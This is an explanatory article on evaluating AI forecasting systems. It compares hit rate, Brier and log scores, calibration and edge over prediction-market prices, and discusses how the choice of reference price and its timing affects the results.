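# Scoring AI forecasters on their edge over the crowd rather than raw accuracy

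## What hit rate, Brier score and edge over the crowd each measure

A forecasting evaluation collects probabilities for future events and scores them once the outcomes are known. Psychologists and meteorologists have tested human forecasters this way for decades. Since the early 2020s, researchers have also tested large language models, often letting them search the web before they answer. Most rankings of these systems use either the hit rate, which is the share of questions a system got right, or the Brier score, a measure of squared error that Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. Neither accounts for the fact that a prediction market may already have a public price for the same question, which a system can look up and repeat. Several recent evaluations therefore report the forecaster's edge, which is the forecaster's score minus the crowd's.

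### From a question to a crowd probability

A forecasting question is a statement about the future that will turn out true or false, with rules written in advance for deciding which. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the benchmark Prophet Arena, gives the example "President Trump will officially meet Emmanuel Macron in 2025." Broader questions are split into several of this kind. For example, "Who will win the NBA championship?" becomes one yes-or-no question per team. The paper's 1,367 events contained 72,136 such yes-or-no questions. A question resolves when its outcome becomes clear and someone records it as 1 for yes or 0 for no. Only resolved questions can be scored.

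On prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, traders buy and sell contracts on these questions. A Yes contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. If it trades at 80 cents, a trader who puts the chance at 90% expects to gain ten cents by buying, and one who puts it at 70% expects to gain by selling, so the price moves until the two sides balance. People usually read a price of 80 cents as a crowd probability of 80%. Because of fees, the Yes and No prices may not add up to $1, so Yang and colleagues rescale them slightly. On Metaculus, a forecasting platform, users enter probabilities directly instead of trading contracts, and the site combines them. With either kind of source, evaluators record the crowd's probability at a fixed moment and use it as the reference price.

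### Hit rate

Hit rate is the share of questions on which the outcome the forecaster called more likely is the one that happened:

hit rate = (forecasts on the correct side of 0.5) ÷ (resolved questions)

Many papers call hit rate "accuracy". It uses only which side of 0.5 a probability falls on, and *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) counts a forecast of exactly 0.5 as half a hit. Forecasts of 0.55 and 0.95 are the same yes-or-no prediction, as *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) points out, although someone deciding whether to buy insurance would treat them very differently.

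Yang and colleagues use two imaginary forecasters to show that hit rate doesn't penalise false certainty. An event has a true chance of 0.6. Alice forecasts 0.6, which is exactly right, and Bob forecasts 1. Both lean towards yes, so both score a hit whenever the event happens, and both have an expected hit rate of 0.6.

### Brier score, log score and proper scoring

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome:

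Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

Here N is the number of resolved questions, pᵢ is the forecast on question i, and xᵢ is the outcome, 1 or 0. Lower scores are better: perfect foresight scores 0, and forecasting 0.5 on every question scores 0.25. Alice misses by 0.4 when the event happens and by 0.6 when it does not, so her expected score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Bob's is 0.6 × 0² + 0.4 × 1² = 0.40.

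The 0.16 between them is the square of Bob's distance from the truth, and the same holds for any forecast. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, a benchmark that records forecasts on a blockchain, give the derivation. If the event has chance q and the forecast is p, the expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term depends only on the event. The term before it is zero only when p equals q, so a forecaster who believes q does best by reporting exactly q.

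A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what it believes. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, state the condition generally. Let S(P, Q) be the expected score of forecast P when the forecaster's belief is Q, with higher scores better. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P, and strictly proper if no forecast other than Q does as well. The Brier score is strictly proper, while hit rate is only proper. Under hit rate, reporting a true belief never lowers the expected score, but Bob's 1 does as well as Alice's 0.6, so a forecaster has no reason to work out a careful probability.

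The other common strictly proper rule is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that happened:

log score = ln(probability of the actual outcome)

A higher log score is better. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, putting 100% on the right outcome scores 0, and putting 0% on it scores minus infinity. Alice's expected log score is about −0.67. Bob's is minus infinity because the outcome he ruled out has a 40% chance of happening. The Brier and log scores differ mainly in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. If an event fails to happen, moving the forecast from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the Brier score only from 0.980 to 0.998, while the log score falls from −4.6 to −6.9. Evaluators who use log scores often limit the penalty. For example, *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of test environments for forecasting systems, treats any probability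 below 0.001 as 0.001.

Hit rate and the Brier score also disagree on real data. In September 2026 Tao and colleagues collected 150 open questions from Polymarket and Kalshi, stored what web search returned while the questions were still open, and later gave the stored results to language models. The models never saw the market price. These are the scores of their last forecasts on the 144 questions that had resolved by the time of the paper:

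| Forecaster | Hit rate | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | 71.9% | 0.176 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 65.3% | 0.208 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 64.2% | 0.217 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 0.218 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 66.0% | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.7% | 0.244 |

DeepSeek's model has the best hit rate of the five and the second-worst Brier score. With 144 questions, the Brier differences among the top four models are within noise, so the table is poor evidence about which of them forecasts best. Claude Sonnet 5 is more clearly behind because it was overconfident when it gave low probabilities. Events it put near 5% happened 38% of the time.

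### Calibration

That last failure is one of calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Events given 70% should happen about 70% of the time. To measure it, evaluators sort forecasts into bins of similar probability and compare each bin's average forecast with the share of its events that happened:

expected calibration error = Σ (nₖ/N) × |average forecast in bin k − share of yes outcomes in bin k|

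where nₖ is the number of forecasts in bin k. Zero is best.

Good calibration is compatible with knowing almost nothing. If 30% of a set of questions resolve yes, a forecaster who answers 0.3 to every one of them has perfect calibration and has said nothing about any particular question. A decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 makes the missing part explicit. Once the forecasts are in bins,

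Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty is m(1 − m), where m is the overall share of yes outcomes, so it depends on the question set, not the forecaster. The calibration term is the formula above with the gaps squared. Resolution (unrelated to a question resolving) is the average squared distance between each bin's share of yes outcomes and m. It is large when a forecaster separates events that will happen from those that will not.

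In Prophet Arena's results, the model Llama-4-Scout had a lower calibration error than the market (0.060 against 0.069) but a much worse Brier score (0.219 against 0.187). Tao and colleagues found something similar when they averaged the forecasts of four of their models. The average was as well calibrated as the market price and spread its probabilities as widely, but it had only about half the market's resolution, a gap that calibration alone would not have shown.

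### Two weaknesses of a raw Brier score

The term q(1 − q) is the best expected score any forecaster can achieve, and it depends on the question. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.0475 for an event with a 95% chance. A forecaster who answers 0.80 for such likely events is off by 15 percentage points but still has an expected score of 0.07, far better than the 0.25 of a perfect forecaster of coin tosses.

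The crowd's Brier score differs by about as much between real question sets. Tao and colleagues dropped markets with prices below 10% or above 90%, and the opening prices of the questions they kept had a Brier score of 0.215. ForecastBench, a continuously updated benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has many questions that are close to settled. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum reanalysis of the benchmark's data, put the market's Brier score there at 0.077. Questions that are close to settled are easier to forecast, so the lower score does not mean that the second crowd was nearly three times as skilled.

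Brier scores also depend on the topic. Li and colleagues gave six models questions from resolved Polymarket markets, without search. On the more recent questions, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 on geopolitics (34 questions) and 0.205 on sports, while its overall score differed from that of the newer Opus 4.6 by only 0.009. A constant forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25, and a constant forecast equal to the overall yes rate scored 0.216. The four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, so using information about individual questions improved on the yes-rate forecast by only 0.024 to 0.033.

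Timing has the same effect, since an event can be very uncertain a week ahead and nearly decided a few hours before it resolves. Yang and colleagues left out all forecasts from the last three hours for this reason. Gneiting and Raftery's general rule is that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations. When forecasters answered different questions, comparing their scores requires a statistical correction called difficulty adjustment.

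The other weakness is that a system can get the market's Brier score without any forecasting of its own, by repeating the market price, which is free and usually good. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on resolved Polymarket questions, using the same research tools, with and without access to the price. Every model moved towards the crowd when it could see the price. The models then scored between 0.186 and 0.215, against 0.189 for the crowd, and none reliably beat it. Removing the price worsened the scores of the leading companies' models by between 0.055 and 0.075, and that of a small open model by about 0.04. The best two systems differed by only 0.002 without the price, so access to the price affected the score far more than the choice between those two systems.

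ForecastBench shows many of its entrants the market price. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, models in the tournament track receive the current market forecast, while those in the baseline track do not. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites this figure against the benchmark, though Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has a stake in the answer. A correlation that high does not prove copying, because a skilled forecaster working alone would also end up near a good price. But the Brier score gives a copier and an independent forecaster the same credit for the same forecast. Dominus found that 442 of 527 ForecastBench entries did significantly worse than the market price.

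### Edge over the crowd

Edge is the reference price's Brier score minus the forecaster's on the same questions. With b for the reference price,

edge = (1/N) × Σ [(bᵢ − xᵢ)² − (pᵢ − xᵢ)²]

A positive edge means the forecaster beat the crowd. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov call this edge the Alpha Score. In their example, the market is at 0.60, the forecaster says 0.80 and the event happens. The market's squared error is 0.16 and the forecaster's is 0.04, so the edge is +0.12. If the event had not happened, the errors would have been 0.36 and 0.64, and the edge would have been −0.28.

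Whether 0.80 was a good forecast depends on the true chance. Applying the earlier formula to the price and to the forecast, the q(1 − q) terms cancel and the expected edge on a question is

(b − q)² − (p − q)²

A forecaster has a positive edge on average when its probability is closer to the true chance than the price is. In the example, the average edge is zero if the true chance is 0.70, halfway between the two forecasts. A forecaster that copies the price has p = b and an edge of zero, however hard the question is. A forecaster still does best on average by reporting the probability it believes, because its answer does not change the price's score.

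The formula also limits how large an edge can be. Even a perfect forecaster, with p = q, has an expected edge of only (b − q)², the square of the market's error. If a price is off by five percentage points, the largest possible expected edge is 0.0025. To average 0.02, a forecaster needs prices that are typically off by 14 points or more. Edge therefore also depends partly on the question set, since badly priced questions allow a larger edge. In the ForecastGym results above, subtraction gives the five models edges between −0.032 for GPT-6.1 Sol and −0.068 for Claude Sonnet 5.

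*Forecast-Dojo* uses a log version of the edge, which is the log of the forecaster's probability for the actual outcome minus the log of the market's. In the example, this edge is +0.29 if the event happens and −0.69 if it does not.

Weather forecasters have compared themselves with a reference for much longer. Their Brier skill score is one minus the ratio of the two scores:

Brier skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ reference Brier score)

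The Brier skill score is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for matching the reference and negative for doing worse. The reference is usually climatology, the historical frequency of the weather in question. For the Fourth of July in Seattle, that would be a smoothed record of the weather there on past Fourths of July. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe their score as a direct descendant of this one, using a difference instead of a ratio and a market price instead of the weather record.

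A ratio measures improvement as a share of the market's error, so a gain of 0.01 counts for about 5% on questions where the market scores 0.215 and 13% where it scores 0.077. The difference is 0.01 in both cases. The ratio also weakens the incentive to be honest. Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. Suppose the price is 0.8 and the forecaster agrees with it. Dividing by the price's squared error magnifies the forecaster's error much more if the event happens, when the divisor is 0.04, than if it doesn't, when the divisor is 0.64. The forecaster therefore gets the best expected skill score by reporting about 0.98 instead of 0.8. Murphy showed that the benefit of such hedging fades as the number of independent forecasts grows. Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*,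 prefers the difference for a related reason, that the ratio is biased and fragile in small samples.

### Who needs which measure

A city official deciding whether to prepare for a flood wants the best available probability, even if the forecaster copied it from a market, so the Brier score and log score are suitable measures. Calibration also matters because the official will act at some threshold. If preparing costs 10 and being caught unprepared costs 100, the official should prepare whenever the chance of a flood exceeds 10%. If events that a forecaster gives a 5% chance actually happen 38% of the time, the official will fail to prepare when they should. Hit rate only measures how often forecasts fall on the right side of 50%. The official could use edge to decide whether to rely on the market price instead, but many practical questions have no market.

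An absolute score is little help to an analyst who already has the market price and is deciding whether to pay for a forecaster too. A forecaster with a Brier score of 0.08 may owe all of that accuracy to the market price. Edge measures whether the analyst would have done better using the forecaster's number instead of the price. This does not fully settle whether the forecaster is worth paying for, because a source that is less accurate than the price overall may still have information the price does not reflect, and a mixture of the two could then beat either. Vaticinus Research, which develops forecasting systems itself, argues for measuring this added information separately from accuracy. In Tao and colleagues' data the distinction made no practical difference, since even a blend weighted towards the market did worse than the market alone.

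A positive edge is encouraging to traders, but it doesn't guarantee a profit after costs. It averages over every question, including those where the difference between the forecast and the price is too small to cover fees and the gap between buying and selling prices. Betting returns, the profit a fixed rule would have made by trading on the forecasts, are closer to what a trader wants to know. On Prophet Arena, GPT-5 had a slightly better Brier score than the market (0.184 against 0.187, within the margin of error), yet a rule that staked a dollar on each question according to its forecasts got back about 94 cents per dollar.

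Researchers tracking AI capability mainly need a scale for comparing models released a year apart with each other and with people. The questions must be unresolved, so that no model can have memorised the answers, and the scores must be adjusted for question difficulty. Epoch AI, a research group that charts AI progress, uses ForecastBench's Brier Index, which puts a difficulty-adjusted Brier score on a scale from 0 to 100. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced the index in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* because Brier scores are in units of squared probability, which few people can read at a glance. The basic formula is (1 − √Brier score) × 100, so always answering 0.5 gives 50.

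A model can copy the market price, so its rank on raw accuracy depends partly on whether it had the price. Afifi and colleagues withhold the price for this reason, and warn that choosing which forecasters see it can reverse a comparison. With edge scoring, zero means that the model did as well as the crowd, but the score is relative to that particular crowd. If traders get better at forecasting over the years, perhaps with help from the same AI systems, a model's edge will fall even if its ability stays constant.

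## Choosing the crowd and the moment its price is taken

A positive edge means little if the reference price was out of date or came from a market where hardly anyone trades. Suppose the recorded price equals the crowd's real estimate plus a random error with mean zero and variance σ². The error raises the price's expected Brier score by σ², so every forecaster that works independently of the recorded price gains σ² of edge without any skill.

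### Real money, play money and forecasting platforms

Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket risk their own money, so they have a reason to correct any wrong price they notice. But most of that money goes to a few topics. Sports betting makes up roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading volume, according to Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026). *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analysed 588 million Polymarket trades and found that about 90% of the money went to sports, politics and cryptocurrency. An evaluation that draws its questions from these sites is weighted towards the same topics. In Prophet Arena, which uses Kalshi, 76% of the events were about sports.

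Many contracts attract little trading. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) studied 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025 and left out any with less than $1,000 of trading. The median contract still drew only $8,982, while the busiest tenth averaged $526,245.

Manifold's users bet play money on a wide range of questions, and its prices tend to overstate the chance of yes. A forum analysis, *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, put the overstatement at about 8 percentage points early in a market's life, 6 at the midpoint and 1 near resolution. The markets with the most trading were no more accurate than the others. Traders betting real money also favour yes. Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, found across 41.6 million Kalshi trades that traders systematically overbet Yes in markets that mostly settle No. A system that lowered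 such prices slightly might therefore show a small edge without knowing anything about the events.

Metaculus users can forecast distant events without tying up money. The site's combined forecast usually takes days rather than minutes to reflect news, according to a discussion of *Predictive performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets*. That older analysis compared the two sites on 64 shared questions, which were not a random sample, and Metaculus had the better Brier score (0.084 against 0.107). Metaculus has also published more than one combined forecast, so an evaluator should state which one serves as the reference. In *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, the community prediction scored 0.127 and the site's own weighted version scored 0.122.

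Prices for the same event can also differ between real-money exchanges. Clinton and Huang, in *Prediction Markets?*, examined more than 2,500 political markets from the last five weeks of the 2024 US presidential campaign. As Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* reports, prices for identical contracts diverged across exchanges. The share of markets that predicted the outcome better than chance was 93% on PredictIt, 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. These shares are weak evidence about which exchange is the best reference, because they are a kind of hit rate and the exchanges did not all list the same questions. The divergence in prices matters more to a designer, because the same forecasts could have a positive edge over one exchange and a negative edge over another. Where two exchanges list a question, the evaluator can record both prices and report the edge over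 each.

### Mid-price, spread and thin trading

Even a single exchange offers several candidates for "the price". Bürgi and colleagues show what Kalshi's market on April's US inflation looked like on 7 May 2025, six days before the figure came out. For the contract on monthly inflation above 0.3%, the cheapest offer to sell Yes (the ask) was 32 cents, and the best offer to buy it (the bid) was 28 cents. The gap of 4 cents is the spread, and the point halfway between the two is the mid-price:

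mid-price = (bid + ask) ÷ 2 = 30 cents

The last trade was at 28 cents, probably because someone accepted the best bid. If the last trader had bought Yes instead, the price would have been 32 cents without anyone's opinion changing. A last-trade price can also be hours or days old.

Prophet Arena stores the last price and the asking prices for Yes and No. In this example the asks were 32 and 72 cents, and rescaling them to add up to 100% gives 30.8%. The same market can be read as 28%, 30% or 30.8%. If inflation came in at 0.3% or below, the squared errors of these three readings would be 0.078, 0.090 and 0.095. The differences are smaller on average, but an evaluator who picked the reading after seeing the outcomes could pick one that made the AI forecaster look better.

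These quotes applied only to small trades. It would have taken just $33.60 to buy all the Yes contracts on offer at 32 cents, and $16.80 to buy all the No contracts on offer at 72 cents. Buying the No contracts would have used up the best bid for Yes and lowered the mid-price.

When the spread is wide, the mid-price may be far from anyone's estimate. Bürgi and colleagues dropped contracts whose final spread exceeded 20 cents. At that width, the mid-price is ten points from either quote, and an error that large adds 0.01 to every independent forecaster's edge. A designer can set a maximum spread and a minimum volume before the evaluation starts, and average the mid-price over an hour or so to reduce the effect of single trades. A spread limit won't catch thin trading on Manifold, where a program called an automated market maker always quotes a price, even if few people have checked it.

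### The favourite–longshot bias

In many betting markets, bets on unlikely outcomes (longshots) lose more per dollar than bets on likely ones. According to Bürgi and colleagues, Kalshi buyers lost over 60% of their money on contracts costing less than 10 cents and made a small profit on those above 50 cents. On Polymarket, buyers lost 19.3 cents per dollar on contracts below 10 cents and earned 0.83 cents per dollar on those at 90 cents or more, though the uncertainty range for the longshot loss includes zero.

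These large losses come from small errors in the probabilities that the prices imply. A 5-cent contract that wins 3% of the time loses 40% of the stake on average, though its price is only two percentage points too high. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe measured the errors on Polymarket directly and found longshot prices 0.23 points too high and favourite prices 0.82 points too low. Bürgi and colleagues' regression for Kalshi implies that a Yes price of 10 cents is about 1.4 points too high and one of 90 cents about 1.3 points too low. Since the largest possible expected edge is the square of the price's error, a forecaster that corrected the Kalshi bias perfectly would gain only about 0.0002 on such questions. The bias affects betting returns much more because they divide the error by a small price.

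The bias also varies too much for one correction to suit every market. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found it clearly in politics and crypto but not in sports. When they weighted events equally instead of contracts, bets on longshots made a profit of 4.1%. Qiu and Qiu's *Time-Varying Favorite–Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) found that in markets on daily maximum temperatures, longshots were too expensive far ahead of time, but the usual pattern reversed in the last 1 to 12 hours and favourites became too expensive. The late error was nearly ten times as large as the early one. Simple recalibration did not improve the prices by a statistically significant amount, which is a reason to use the raw price as the reference.

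### When to read the price

On ForecastBench, the market price that forecasters see is ten days older than the price the benchmark uses to score them. Dominus compared the two on 3,175 resolved questions. The older price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767, so a system that repeated the price in its prompt would have an average edge of −0.0076. The Forecasting Research Institute told Dominus that it uses the newer price because tournament entrants have their own tools. That is reasonable for a system that searches the web on the day its forecast is due, but a system that works only from the prompt loses points for news it could not see.

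The opposite mismatch, a reference price older than the forecaster's information, inflates the forecaster's score by giving it credit for reading the news, and some entrants can exploit this deliberately. The fair reference is the price at the moment the forecaster's information ends. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) uses this reference. It picks a past date for each resolved Polymarket question, lets the model search only Reddit posts written before that date, and compares the forecast with the market's price on the same date. The traders, however, could read far more than Reddit.

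Even with matched dates, the result depends on how far away resolution is. Yang and colleagues compared Brier scores in Prophet Arena at different times before resolution. Several leading models of 2025 beat the market when resolution was far off. Both improved as it approached, but the market improved faster and overtook the models. They suggest that models are good at combining background knowledge when there is little news, while traders react faster once news arrives. The models could see the current Kalshi price, so their early advantage shows that they adjusted it well, not that they would have beaten it without seeing it.

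Some of the market's late advantage comes from newer information rather than better judgement. Kalshi keeps some sports markets open during the game, so traders can watch the score while the model works from search results collected earlier. Yang and colleagues exclude the last three hours before closing to remove this advantage. The remaining forecasts still cluster near closing, because each one is scheduled halfway between the previous forecast and the closing time. A question that opens eight days before closing gets forecasts at eight, four, two and one days, then at twelve and six hours. Averaging over all of them hides the crossover, so an evaluator should report edge separately for each range of lead times.

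Choosing the price date by counting back from resolution can also bias the comparison. Consider questions on whether a law will pass by December. Any that resolve early resolve yes, so prices taken in June, "one week before resolution", all come from questions that turned out yes. Those prices will look too low, and any forecaster that leans towards yes will seem to have an edge. Fixing the forecast dates in advance avoids this.

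### Matching the price to a model's training cutoff

A model without web search knows nothing about events after its training data ends, while a closing price reflects everything up to the last trade. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, tried to remove this advantage. He asked 15 models about resolved Manifold questions, without search, and compared each model with Manifold's price at that model's training cutoff. On the 208 questions in the main set, the models' Brier scores were still between 1.61 and 2.64 times the market's. These are five of the 15:

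| Model | Training cutoff | Model's Brier score | Market's Brier score at cutoff | Ratio | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 0.394 | 0.232 | 1.70 | −0.162 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | September 2024 | 0.328 | 0.204 | 1.61 | −0.124 |
| Gemini Flash | January 2025 | 0.286 | 0.142 | 2.01 | −0.144 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | January 2025 | 0.377 | 0.143 | 2.64 | −0.234 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.273 | 0.132 | 2.06 | −0.141 |

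At closing, the market's score was 0.098, less than half of what it had been in December 2023. The choice of date therefore changed the market's score by more than most of the differences between models. It also affects how the models rank. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best Brier score of all 15 models, but GPT-5.4 Mini had a better ratio and edge because it was compared with an earlier, less accurate price. Using the market price at each model's own cutoff can compare that model with the crowd, but it does not rank the models against each other.

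The matching is also imperfect for the models with the earliest and latest cutoffs. For the four models with the earliest cutoffs, about a quarter of the markets had no bets yet, so Douven used the opening price, which is 0.5 unless the market's creator changes it. Excluding these markets, the ratios ranged from 1.40 to 2.68. For the models with the latest cutoffs, most questions had already resolved (156 of 208 for Claude Sonnet 4.6). The matched price for those questions is the closing price, and the model may have seen the answer in training.

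The September 2024 group is the cleanest comparison because only 27 questions had resolved by then and most markets were already trading. Its four models had ratios from 1.61 to 1.91. But all 15 models did worse than a constant forecast of 0.5, which scores 0.25. The study is good evidence that models answering from memory are far behind an active market, but it provides little evidence about systems that can search.

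### Which questions leave room for an edge

Dominus found that about half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within 0.05 of 0 or 1, and in Bürgi and colleagues' Kalshi data, about two-thirds of prices were below 10 cents or above 90. On such questions, a forecaster can gain little over the crowd but lose much more. If the price is 0.03 and the true chance is 0.01, a perfect forecast has an expected edge of 0.0004. If the price of 0.03 is correct and the forecaster says 0.20, the expected edge is −0.029.

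This helps to explain a pattern in Dominus's data. The average forecaster compared best with the market on questions where the price was closest to 0.5, and worst where the market was nearly certain. The gap between these two groups was 0.035. Among the 90 entries that beat the market or were statistically indistinguishable from it, the gap was only 0.013, presumably because good forecasters rarely give a 20% chance to events that are almost impossible. A weak system could therefore raise its average edge considerably by answering more of the uncertain questions, without forecasting any better. A designer can prevent this by giving every system the same questions and reporting edge for each band of prices.

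Filtering out nearly settled questions is also legitimate if the filter uses a price from before the forecasts. Filtering by outcome can distort edge badly. Ye and colleagues started from 3,427 resolved markets, 83% of which had resolved No, and selected 216 with almost equal numbers of each outcome. Their main results are the models' own Brier scores, but computing edge on such a set would be unfair to the market. As an extreme example, if every price had been 0.17, the share of Yes outcomes in the full set, the market's Brier score on a set with half Yes outcomes would be 0.5 × 0.83² + 0.5 × 0.17² = 0.36. A forecaster that always answers 0.5 would score 0.25, giving it an edge of +0.11.

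### Questions without a usable crowd

Many of the questions people most want answered have no market. A company's internal plans are private, and a bet on the 2040s ties up money for years. Even when long-dated contracts exist, their prices can be misleading. Bürgi and colleagues cite earlier research on the exchange InTrade, which found that long before closing, contracts on longshots were too expensive and contracts on favourites were too cheap, because traders discount distant payouts.

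Conditional questions concern what would happen if another event happened first, such as how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Markets rarely offer them, according to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, because the exchange has to refund everyone if the condition is not met and because these questions attract fewer customers than sports. Causal questions are even harder to offer, since nobody can observe what the economy would have done under the other party to determine which bets to pay.

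Good results on ordinary questions may not carry over to these. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year before Alexander's article, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute is now working on a new benchmark that uses Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, for causal questions. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it many times to estimate the true probability q. They can then measure a forecast's squared distance from q without needing a crowd. It is unknown whether skill at forecasting a game is a good indicator of skill at forecasting economies.

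For real events, the simplest substitute for a price is a base rate, the share of similar questions that resolved yes. Li and colleagues used one in their September 2026 study of 3,000 Polymarket questions. Forecasting the base rate for every question scored 0.216 (lower is better), which corresponds to a yes rate of about 32%. Four Claude models beat that score. Li and colleagues also tested two small Qwen models. The larger one scored 0.210, statistically indistinguishable from the base rate, and the smaller one did worse, at 0.234. They did not compare any model with market prices and list this as a limitation. Beating a base rate shows that a system gets some information from the individual question, but a system that copied market prices would normally beat it too.

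The base rate also has to come from suitable questions. If there is one yes-or-no question for each of a league's 30 teams and only one resolves yes, a constant forecast of 1 in 30 scores 0.032. If these questions were pooled with coin-toss questions, the overall base rate would be far from the rate for either group, and any forecaster that could tell the groups apart would look skilled. It is safer to compute a separate rate for each type of question, using earlier questions, before the evaluation begins. Li and colleagues took theirs from the outcomes of the test questions, which no forecaster could have known in advance.

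A panel of peers is another substitute. The evaluator asks several people or systems the same question and uses their mean or median as the reference, much as Metaculus's peer score compares each user with the others. The result depends heavily on the choice of panel. Douven cites an earlier study in which the median of 12 language models was statistically indistinguishable from 925 human tournament forecasters on 31 questions. He argues that this is consistent with his own result because people who each answer once are easier to match than traders who keep reacting to news and to one another. Hiring superforecasters would raise the standard, but Alexander estimates that it would cost thousands of dollars and take weeks.

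A panel of language models is cheap but less diverse than its size suggests. The squared errors of Li and colleagues' six models on recent questions had an average correlation of 0.62, so the models tended to be wrong on the same questions. An edge over such a panel may only mean that a system avoided a mistake the panel's models shared.

Some questions have a crowd whose price should not be used as a reference, because they resolve on the state of the market itself. Douven excluded a Manifold question that would resolve "to the side with the most holders at market close". Its price is not an estimate of any outside event, and traders can change the answer by buying. A related problem arises with questions about a future price, such as whether a candidate's price will be above 60 cents on Friday. If the price is 58 cents today, that is the market's estimate of the candidate's chance of winning,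 not of the chance that the price will be above 60 cents on Friday. The proper reference would be the price of a contract on the Friday question, and if no such contract exists, the question has no crowd.

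## Subtracting the crowd's score, and when this changes the ranking

When every system has answered the same questions, edge scoring ranks them in the same order as the Brier score, because it subtracts the crowd's score equally from each. The subtraction only shows which systems beat the crowd, since those get a positive number. The order can change if systems answered different questions, or if the evaluator does more than subtract.

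### Systems that answer the same questions

The formula for edge splits into two averages:

edge = (1/N) × Σ (bᵢ − xᵢ)² − (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

The first average is the price's Brier score and the second is the forecaster's. The first depends only on prices and outcomes, so it is the same for every system that answered these N questions. If one system's Brier score is 0.02 lower than another's, its edge is 0.02 higher. Ranking systems from highest to lowest edge therefore gives the same order as ranking them from lowest to highest Brier score. The same is true of the log version of edge, because the argument doesn't depend on squaring the errors.

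Here is an example with four questions and three systems:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Brier score | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | | |
| Price | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.2050 | 0 |
| System A | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.2061 | −0.0011 |
| System B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.1125 | +0.0925 |
| System C | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.1425 | +0.0625 |

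System A copies the price except on question 1, where it is slightly less confident. In every row the Brier score and the edge add up to 0.205. B ranks first, C second and A third on both measures, and B leads C by 0.03 on each.

Subtracting the crowd's score does add a zero point, where a forecaster scores the same as the market price. A's edge of −0.0011 shows that it would have done slightly better by submitting the price unchanged, which readers can't tell from its Brier score of 0.2061 alone. An evaluator can give readers the same information by including the price as a row in a table of Brier scores.

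The choice of reference price does not affect the ranking if every system is compared with the same price. If ForecastBench scored entrants against the older price that they are shown, every entrant's edge would rise by about 0.0076, which could turn a small negative edge positive. The ranking can change when the reference price differs between systems, as in Douven's comparison of each model with the price at its own training cutoff.

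Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe the Brier score and edge together as a "two-dimensional" measure of forecasting quality. Yet in their own simulation, where all agents answer the same questions, the two scores add up to 0.1995 for every agent, give or take rounding, so the second column repeats the first. Their breakdown of edge is more informative. It applies Murphy's decomposition to both Brier scores, and the uncertainty term cancels because it depends only on the questions:

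edge = (forecaster's resolution − price's resolution) + (price's calibration error − forecaster's calibration error)

The simulated agent named after Gemini 3 Pro had an edge of +0.0034, of which 0.0028 came from better calibration and 0.0006 from better resolution. The one named after Claude Opus 4.5 had an edge of +0.0049 because its better resolution than the price outweighed its worse calibration. Two similar edges can therefore come from different strengths, though these figures are not evidence about the real models.

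### What edge would have changed on ForecastBench

Vaticinus Research checked the equivalence on ForecastBench's data in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*. The check covered 25 rounds from July 2024 to May 2026, with 370,972 forecasts on resolved market questions from 342 configurations, each one a model with a particular kind of prompt. Within a round, all configurations answer the same questions. As the algebra guarantees, the two rankings matched in all 25 rounds, and the sum of Brier score and edge was identical across configurations up to rounding error.

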